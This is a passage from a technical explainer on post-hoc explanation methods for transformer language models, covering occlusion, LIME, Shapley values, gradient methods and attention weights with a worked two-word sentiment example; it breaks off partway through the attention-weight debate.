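# Post-hoc attribution and concept-based explanations of transformer language models

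## What a post-hoc explanation of a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts or labels text using numbers learned from a large body of writing. The basic version of BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, has 110 million of these numbers. That is small by present standards, but nobody can tell by reading them why the model labelled a particular film review negative. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to find the reason for one output, or for the model's behaviour in general, through computations on the trained model that leave it unchanged.

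People want these explanations for different purposes. A developer may want to check whether an error came from a word that should not have mattered. A clinician may want to know whether a suggested diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that a bank has proposed for drawing those reasons from a machine-learning model.

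Most of these requests come down to two questions: which parts of the input mattered, and which ideas inside the model mattered. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) word these questions in nearly the same way and add a third, about which training texts an output resembles, that calls for different methods. Feature attribution addresses the first question by giving each word or word piece a score for its influence on the output. Researchers obtain the scores by altering the input, using gradients or attention weights, or passing relevance backward through the network. Concept-based explanation addresses the second question by looking for patterns in the model's internal numbers that a person can name, such as "sports" or "sarcasm", and estimating how much each contributed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes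 both approaches from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the algorithm that the network runs.

### Tokens, activations and logits

BERT and the models behind today's chatbots share an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a running sum, which is the most convenient view for explaining these models.

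The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 tokens in BERT). Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, which consists of 768 numbers in BERT-base. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in BERT-base), and each layer adds to the vector at every position. The vector that a layer computes for a token is the token's activation at that layer. The embedding of "good" is the same in every text, but the activation for "good" a few layers up depends on the words around it.

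Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it does so with several heads working in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head compares the activation $x_i$ with the activation $x_j$ at every position it has access to, and converts the comparisons into weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

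Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d_h$ is the size of the head. The head then outputs the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are also learned matrices, and the model adds the outputs of all heads to $x_i$. The feed-forward block treats each position separately. It multiplies the activation $x_i$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, and adds the result to the activation. Current models also rescale the activation before each block, which is called layer normalisation.

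To predict a token, the model multiplies the last activation by a final matrix $W_U$, which yields one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so a token $w$ with logit $z_w$ gets probability $e^{z_w}/\sum_v e^{z_v}$.

Because the softmax denominator includes every logit, a word can lower the probability of "joy" without changing the logit for "joy", by raising the logit for "surprise". An explanation therefore has to specify its target, the number it explains. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025), a software library that offers both attribution and concept methods, uses the logit by default for this reason. The target can also be the difference between two logits, in which case the explanation is about why the model scored one answer higher than another.

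If we set aside the final normalisation, the logits are exactly the sum of the contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding, each multiplied by $W_U$. This is a sum over parts of the network, but people who ask for an explanation usually want a sum over words. By the upper layers, the activation at any position mixes information from many tokens and has passed through nonlinear functions. Explanation methods differ in how they assign credit from the parts of the network back to the words, or to nameable ideas.

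### One label, or one token after another

BERT is an encoder in which each token can attend to all the others, on the left and on the right. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by hiding 15% of the tokens in a text and having it predict them. To turn it into a classifier, they use the last-layer activation of CLS, a special token at the start of every input. A new matrix with a row for each class maps this activation to logits, for instance one for "positive" and one for "negative". They then train the network and the matrix together on labelled examples. This step matters for explanation because the CLS activation is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before this training. The trained classifier produces one short list of logits for each input, and there is usually one prediction to explain.

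A decoder, the type behind chatbots, lets each token attend only to itself and to what came before it. It produces a probability for every possible next token, one token is chosen, and the longer text goes back in. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the answer so far, which is the form Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take as their starting point. An answer of 200 tokens is thus 200 predictions. Scoring every earlier token for each of them gives a table of numbers where the classifier gave a row, and the answer's own early tokens are among the inputs to its later ones. (A third type, the encoder-decoder, joins the two halves; its original use was translation.)

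Much of the explanation literature was developed on encoders, and it is still relevant because encoders remain a sensible choice for sorting and labelling text. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder that takes inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared encoders and decoders trained in matching pairs. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the encoders typically beat decoders of the next larger size. The decoders led on generative tasks, by more than six points at a billion parameters. However, an explanation method that works on a 12-layer classifier may not work on a large generative model.

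### Explaining afterwards, or building it in

The alternative to a post-hoc explanation is a model that is interpretable by design. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from the model without necessarily showing its mechanism. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a sharper test, under which a model is interpretable by design if the parts that carry the explanation are part of the computation that produces its output, so that changing them changes the output directly. A separate program that imitates the model, or a second network trained on its activations, is not part of that computation.

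Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, making the model unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, but the user does not know where. Rudin's counter-example is a set of three rules about age and past crimes that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in US courts.

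The argument is strong for tables of data with a few meaningful columns, the case where Rudin makes it most firmly. It applies less easily to language, where the columns would be words and no short list of rules seems likely to suffice. Designers of language models have instead tried to build concepts into the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, which computes its logits as an exact sum of concept contributions plus a remainder. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. They describe its interpretability guarantee as covering specified questions about the model, not every neuron in it. The approach helps only people who use a model trained this way.

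Post-hoc methods have a practical advantage over designing a model to be interpretable. They can be applied to the model that was in use after something has gone wrong, and they cannot make it perform worse, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in their survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. Models designed to be interpretable can also mislead. Researchers long treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of what a model relied on, until experiments cast doubt on this. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) criticizes proponents of both approaches for assuming that their explanations are true of the model. That criticism seems right, and it means that each method needs evidence that its explanations are accurate, whichever approach it belongs to.

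Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one input, and a global explanation covers the whole model. The 2021 survey gives the example of an imagined classifier that assigns the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only an 18% probability of being negative, although the phrase is negative. A local explanation would identify the words that pushed the prediction towards positive. A global explanation might show that the classifier generally gives too little weight to whatever follows "but". Some explanations fall between the two and cover a single class, for example by identifying the concepts that matter for "negative" across a whole dataset. Attribution scores are local, and generalising from them is risky because, as Lipton points out, a one-pixel shift can produce a very different map of what mattered to an image classifier. Concept methods work at both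 levels, since the same concept can be important for a class and active in a given sentence.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

If an explanation highlights "unfulfilling" in a review that the model classifies as negative, most readers will find it convincing, whether or not the model used the word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness in the terms the field still uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

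An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful. If a model relies on a full stop, a faithful explanation of its prediction will look absurd. The dangerous case is a plausible explanation that is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of re-offending together with a reason, and assumes that the model used that reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models write about themselves, reports that studies have found people are often persuaded by such explanations even when the prediction is wrong.

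An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

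An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that predicts re-arrest from race. It could agree with a scoring system on nearly every case because race correlates with age and criminal record in the data, but it would be false if the system never takes race as an input.

Faithfulness can only be tested indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls its validation an open problem because the tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Shanklin and colleagues show that for any two of three widely used measures, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite order. They attribute this to gaps in the definition "accurately reflects the model", which does not specify what exactly an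 explanation claims, which altered inputs to compare with the real one, or how to combine the comparisons. On this view, two measures can conflict without either being mistaken, although one may be better suited to a given use, such as a notice to a loan applicant.

Jacovi and Goldberg had drawn a milder conclusion from a similar difficulty. Because an explanation simplifies, one can always find an input on which it fails, and we learn little by calling it "unfaithful" for that reason. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The evidence on attribution and concept methods is easier to use when read this way.

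### A model of two words

A very small example shows that part of the difficulty has nothing to do with the size or opacity of the network. Take a model that scores the sentiment of the phrase "not good". Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $g$ do the same for "good". The score is

$$f(n,g) = 2g - 3ng$$

where a positive number means favourable and a negative one unfavourable. There are only four possible inputs.

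| Input | $n$ | $g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | −1 |

This model is as transparent as a model can be. It is a sum of terms for single inputs and pairs of inputs, a form that Gao and colleagues list among the classic designs for interpretability. The table shows everything the model can do, so no test could reveal more about it.

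Suppose we want to know how much each word contributed to the score of −1. On its own, "good" adds 2, but next to "not" it lowers the score from 0 to −1. "Not" has no effect on its own, but it lowers the score by 3 when "good" is present. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that highlighting words by importance presupposes that the parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption fails here because the term $-3ng$ depends on both words. One could call the product $ng$ a concept, "negated praise", and report that it contributed −3 while "good" contributed 2. This is a fair description of the inside of the model, but an attribution method has to return one number for "not" and one for "good", and the description does not determine how to divide the −3 between them.

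## Attribution by altering the input and by gradients

The most direct way to measure a word's contribution is to change the text and run the model again. Someone with access to the model's internals can also compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to very small changes in the input. Both approaches need a rule for dividing effects that words share, such as the −3 in the two-word model, and methods use different rules.

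Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ words in a text, and let $f(S)$ be the target when only the words in $S$ remain. For "not good", $f(N)$ is −1, and the score of the empty text, $f(\varnothing)$, is 0.

### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion removes one word, runs the model on the remaining text and records the difference:

$$o_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing "not" raises the score from −1 to 2, so "not" gets an attribution of −3. Removing "good" raises it from −1 to 0, so "good" gets −1.

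In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased each word in turn from sentences in film reviews and recorded the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Their models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. "Masterpiece" and "dreadful" were among the highest-scoring words, as expected. The negative scores were more useful because they identified words that the model would have done better without, such as "skip" in a positive sentence that told readers to skip work to see the film. A negative score means that the word misled the model because Li and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label. If they had measured the probability of the label that the model preferred, the same word could have appeared as support for a wrong prediction.

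Occlusion can underestimate the importance of redundant words. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", either word may be enough for the model to classify it as positive. Removing only one then changes the output little, so both words get scores near zero, even though removing both would change the label.

### Fitting a line to many altered copies

LIME removes several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by making many copies of the text, each without a random selection of its words. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which words a copy keeps. They run the model on every copy and then look for the linear formula that best reproduces the results, minimising

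$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. The weight $\pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. For text, the distance $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity, which equals $1-\sqrt{m/d}$ for a copy with $m$ of the $d$ words. The user chooses the width $\sigma$ and the maximum number of words that receive a score.

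The two-word model allows only four copies, so we can do the fit by hand. If all four count equally, the best formula is $0.75 - 1.5n + 0.5g$, which gives "good" a positive coefficient. If "not good" instead has weight 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the coefficients become −2.4 for "not" and −0.4 for "good". As the weight of the empty text shrinks to zero, they approach the occlusion scores, −3 and −1. The kernel width can therefore determine whether a word appears to have helped or hurt, and there is no obviously right value for it.

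The fit can also be poor. With equal weights, the formula gives −0.25 for "not good", while the model gives −1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest showing users an estimate of how well the explanation fits, which seems a sensible minimum.

LIME can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One explanation gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

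### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Suppose we start from an empty text and add the words one at a time, crediting each with the change it causes on arrival. The credit depends on the order. If "not" comes first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the score by 1. If "good" comes first, it adds 2, and "not" then subtracts 3. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, is the average over all orders. "Not" gets $(0-3)/2 = -1.5$ and "good" gets $(-1+2)/2 = +0.5$. In general,

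$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

The two scores sum to −1, the difference between the full text and the empty one. This must happen, because the changes along any order add up to that difference. The property is called completeness. For an input $x$ and a baseline input $x'$, the neutral input that serves as the point of comparison, it requires

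$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Occlusion lacks this property: its scores for "not good" sum to −4.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that consist of a constant plus one term for each feature present, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The terms must add up to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The theorem takes $f(S)$ as given, so whoever applies it must still decide what the model receives in place of the missing words.

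Exact computation requires $f(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets. KernelSHAP estimates the values with LIME's regression, but replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of words that a copy keeps. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all copies included, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the formula has to match the model at both. In the two-word model, this fixes the constant at 0 and forces the scores to sum to −1. The best remaining compromise between $f(\text{not}) = 0$ and $f(\text{good}) = 2$ is −1.5 and +0.5.

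KernelSHAP's weights follow a very different pattern from LIME's. For a 20-word text, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.05, as does a copy that keeps only one word. A copy with ten words has a weight of about one millionth. LIME's weights keep falling as words are removed, but KernelSHAP's rise again near the empty text, so the effect of "good" on its own still influences the score.

In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the copies, so its output is an estimate. An earlier version of Lundberg and Lee's work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), compared the regression with averaging over a sample of orders. The regression was much more accurate on two decision trees.

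### Sobol indices

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, borrowed a technique that engineers use to find out which inputs make a simulation's output vary. They remove words at random and measure how much of the resulting variance in the target each word accounts for. The first-order index covers a word's effect on its own, and the total index adds every combination in which it takes part:

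$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} \qquad\qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid z_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Here $z_{\sim i}$ stands for the presence or absence of every word except $i$. If each word of "not good" is kept with probability one half, "not" alone explains 47% of the variance, "good" alone explains 5%, and their interaction explains the remaining 48%. The total indices are therefore 0.95 for "not" and 0.53 for "good".

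The gap between a word's two indices shows how much of its effect depends on other words, which none of the earlier scores show. However, variance has no sign, so the indices do not show whether "good" raised or lowered the score. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes its sign from occlusion. Another drawback is that their masks remove half of the words on average, so the scores describe how the model behaves on badly damaged text. Fel and colleagues note that in film reviews the masks often remove words that were critical to the decision.

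### Gradients as very small alterations

A word is either in the text or not, but its embedding is a list of numbers, and numbers can change by any amount. The gradient with respect to one input number $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a one at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This is the effect of an alteration per unit of its size, as the size goes to zero. Saliency uses the absolute value of the gradient as the score. Gradient × input multiplies the signed gradient by $x_i$ and thereby estimates what would happen if $x_i$ went all the way to zero and $f$ continued in a straight line.

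To apply this to the two-word model, let $n$ and $g$ take any value between 0 and 1. The gradients are $-3g$ and $2-3n$, which are −3 and −1 at "not good". Gradient × input agrees with occlusion here because the score is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. A transformer's output is not linear in this way, so the two methods can differ.

The link also holds for regression. C-LIME, a version of LIME, adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input numbers instead of removing words, then fits a linear formula to the results. The best coefficient is the covariance between $\varepsilon_i$ and the output, divided by $\sigma^2$. Because the noise is Gaussian, this equals the average gradient over the noisy inputs. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, this average becomes the ordinary gradient. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*,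 showed that eight popular methods, including occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and plain gradients, all fit a linear formula to the model. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its gradients.

A gradient can miss an effect that has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the function would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

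### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1.

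Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, $f$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(x')$. For "not good" with the baseline $(0,0)$, the line consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. "Not" gets $\int_0^1 -3\alpha\,d\alpha = -1.5$ and "good" gets $\int_0^1 (2-3\alpha)\,d\alpha = +0.5$, the same as their Shapley values.

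Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here because the score is a sum of products of the inputs. They disagree on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. They justified the straight line as the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four sets of conditions that each single out Integrated Gradients within a specified class of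 methods.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, and they advise checking this each time. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, so with one step and a baseline of zero it is the same as gradient × input. With 20 steps, the scores for the two-word model are −1.575 and +0.425, and their sum misses the correct total by 15%. With 300 steps, the error is 1%. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step would give the exact answer for this model even with one step.

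### Averaging over baselines and over noise

GradientSHAP avoids the choice of a single baseline input by drawing many from a dataset. For each one, it picks a random point on the line to the real input and takes the gradient there:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\right]$$

The scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines, apart from sampling error. If the four possible inputs of the two-word model are equally common in the data, "not" gets −1.125 and "good" gets −0.125. The sign of "good" has changed again because half of the baselines now contain "not", and "good" lowers the output when "not" is present.

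SmoothGrad averages over noise instead. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the gradients of image classifiers fluctuate sharply between images that look identical, and proposed averaging them over $K$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

*SmoothGrad* (2017) also combined the procedure with Integrated Gradients. SquareGrad squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies of the input.

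In the two-word model, the average gradients stay at −3 for "not" and −1 for "good" whatever the noise level. SquareGrad gives $9 + 9\sigma^2$ for "not" and $1 + 9\sigma^2$ for "good". VarGrad gives $9\sigma^2$ for both, because the gradient of each word varies only through the term $-3ng$, which they share. This agrees with a theorem in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) that VarGrad depends on the higher derivatives of the model and not on the gradient itself. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe VarGrad as an estimate of the gradient of a smoothed model, which is right for SmoothGrad with signed gradients but cannot be right for VarGrad. SquareGrad is the square of the SmoothGrad score plus the VarGrad score, so SquareGrad and VarGrad coincide when the average gradient is zero, as *A Benchmark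 for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out.

### Why "good" gets two different signs

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Gradient × input | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Shapley values | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0,0) | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

The score of "not good" is the sum of 2 for "good" and −3 for the two words together. Occlusion and gradient × input assign the whole −3 to each word, so "good" gets $2-3=-1$ and the total includes the −3 twice. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients assign half of the −3 to each word, so "good" gets $2-1.5=+0.5$.

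Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a general version of this relationship in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Their result covers any method that is complete, gives zero to inputs the model ignores, and scores a sum of two models by adding the scores for each. On a smooth model, such a method's output equals the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus an attribution of the contribution from the model's curvature. In the two-word model, the curvature contributes +1.5 to each word.

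Both signs are correct, because the two methods make different comparisons. Occlusion compares the text with the same text minus one word, and deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score. Shapley values start from an empty text and average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words can be added, and on average adding "good" raises the score. An editor deciding which word to cut needs the occlusion score, while someone who wants an itemised account of the total score needs a complete method. Theorems about what such scores can establish in general further limit both uses.

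A third option is to give the pair its own score. The Shapley–Taylor index, one of several interaction methods that Sarpong and Commey describe, gives 0 for "not", 2 for "good" and −3 for the two together, matching the terms in the model's own formula. But a 20-word text has 190 pairs, and few readers will study them all.

### What replaces a missing word

Painting over part of an image in grey is a fairly natural way to remove it, but text has no equivalent. Deleting a word shifts the position of every later token and may change the statement, as when "not a good film" becomes "not a film". Replacing the word with BERT's mask token preserves the positions, but the labelled examples used to train a BERT-based classifier usually don't contain this token, and many decoders don't have one.

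Shilpika and colleagues avoid both by averaging over everything that could have stood in the gap. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } i)\;P(t \text{ at } i \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

where $t$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and the model's own probabilities determine how much each replacement counts. This is a more principled notion of absence than deletion, but a direct calculation requires a run for every vocabulary entry at every position.

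Shapley values raise the same problem in another form. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given the words in $S$, then approximate it by treating the features as independent, although words depend on each other. Suppose a model reacts to "San" and ignores "Francisco". If "Francisco" is present and "San" is missing, the expected output is nearly the same as for the full name, because the missing word is almost certainly "San". "Francisco" then receives credit even though the model ignores it. If we instead replace the missing word without regard to the other words, "Francisco" receives no credit, but the model has to process texts that nobody would write.

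Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree on whether the conditional version is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that it treats association as causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the alternative evaluates the model on implausible inputs. The first argument seems stronger when the goal is to find out what a model uses, because an explanation that credits a word the model ignored is plainly false.

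For Integrated Gradients, the baseline input plays this role. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and to which the model gives a score near zero. For text, they use all-zero embeddings. No word has such an embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero represents a completely unimportant word. In a translation model, they zeroed the embeddings of all tokens except the start and end markers. Other possible baselines are the mask token and the padding token, which fills up short inputs.

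Completeness holds for every baseline, so it cannot be used to choose one. With "good" as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives −3 to "not" and 0 to "good", which add up to the change in output from 2 for "good" to −1 for "not good". These attributions explain why "not good" scores lower than "good", but not why it scores lower than an empty input.

### Units, targets and vectors

Tokens are often fragments of words, so the library by Poché and colleagues reports scores for whole words by default, with tokens and sentences as alternatives. With Integrated Gradients, adding up the scores of the fragments preserves completeness. With occlusion, the result depends on the unit removed, so removing "not good" as a single phrase gives −1, whereas the scores for the separate words sum to −4. LIME's original treatment of text records only whether a word is present, so a word that occurs three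 times gets one score for all three.

Attributions also depend on whether the target is a logit or a probability. Suppose the score of the two-word model is the logit for "favourable" and the logit for "unfavourable" is fixed at zero. Then "not good" has a 27% probability of being favourable, against 50% for the empty text and 88% for "good". The Shapley values for this probability are about −0.306 for "not" and +0.075 for "good", so "not" appears about four times as important as "good" instead of three. The choice of target affects gradients more when the model is confident, because the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.00005 at a logit of 10. In the original papers, Ribeiro and colleagues explain probabilities, while Li and colleagues use log-probabilities.

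Each token in BERT-base has 768 input numbers and therefore 768 gradients, which a gradient method must combine into one score. One option is the length, or norm, of the gradient vector, which *BayesGrad* (2018) uses to score the atoms of a molecule. The norm is the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that a small step in any direction can produce. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token supports or opposes the output. The alternative is the dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding, which is the sum of gradient × input over the 768 numbers. This score can be positive or negative, and it estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero.

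The gradient's norm and its dot product with the embedding can give very different scores. If a token's embedding is $(1,2)$ and the gradient is $(2,-1)$, the gradient's norm is 2.2 but the dot product is 0. The model is sensitive to this token, but shrinking its embedding slightly would leave the output unchanged. For Integrated Gradients, only the plain sum over embedding dimensions preserves completeness.

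### How many times the model has to run

For a text of 20 words, with words as the units, the methods require the following.

| Method | Runs | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 21 | one per word, plus the original |
| LIME | chosen by the user | number of altered copies |
| Shapley values, exact | 1,048,576 | $2^{20}$ subsets |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | 19 per order, plus 2 | full and empty texts are shared |
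| KernelSHAP | at least 21 | number of altered copies |
| Sobol indices | 704 | $K(d+2)$, with $K=32$ |
| Saliency, gradient × input | 1 gradient | none |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | number of steps |
| GradientSHAP | 1 gradient per sample | number of samples |
| SmoothGrad, SquareGrad, VarGrad | 50 gradients | number of noisy copies |

The figure for Sobol indices uses the setting that Fel and colleagues chose for images. The 50 noisy copies for SmoothGrad follow a recommendation reported in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), also for images. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in a timing example for LIME. Poché and colleagues give much lower typical figures for their library, 10 to 100 runs or 5 to 20 gradients. With so few copies, LIME and KernelSHAP have little data for estimating 20 coefficients, and repeating them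 with different random copies may give noticeably different scores.

A gradient takes more computation than a single run of the network because it requires a backward pass as well as a forward one. Each gradient also covers only one target, so a gradient method needs a new one for every class it explains. Occlusion can explain all the classes with the same runs, since each run on an altered text yields the logits for every class. However, the number of gradients does not grow with the number of words, which is important for long documents.

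## Attribution by attention weights and relevance propagation

Each attention head in a transformer assigns weights to the tokens it can access, and these weights look like an attribution. Reading them takes no computation beyond the run that produced the output. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights explain the output. Later methods either combine the weights across layers or use rules to pass the logit backward through the network.

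### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then apply one attention layer, so each word has a single weight.

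On sentences from film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Replacing the model's recurrent layer with one that processes each word separately raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.69. The agreement was probably poor because the weight on a word applies to an activation that also contains information from the surrounding words, as activations in the upper layers of a transformer do.

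Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights at random also often changed the output little. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

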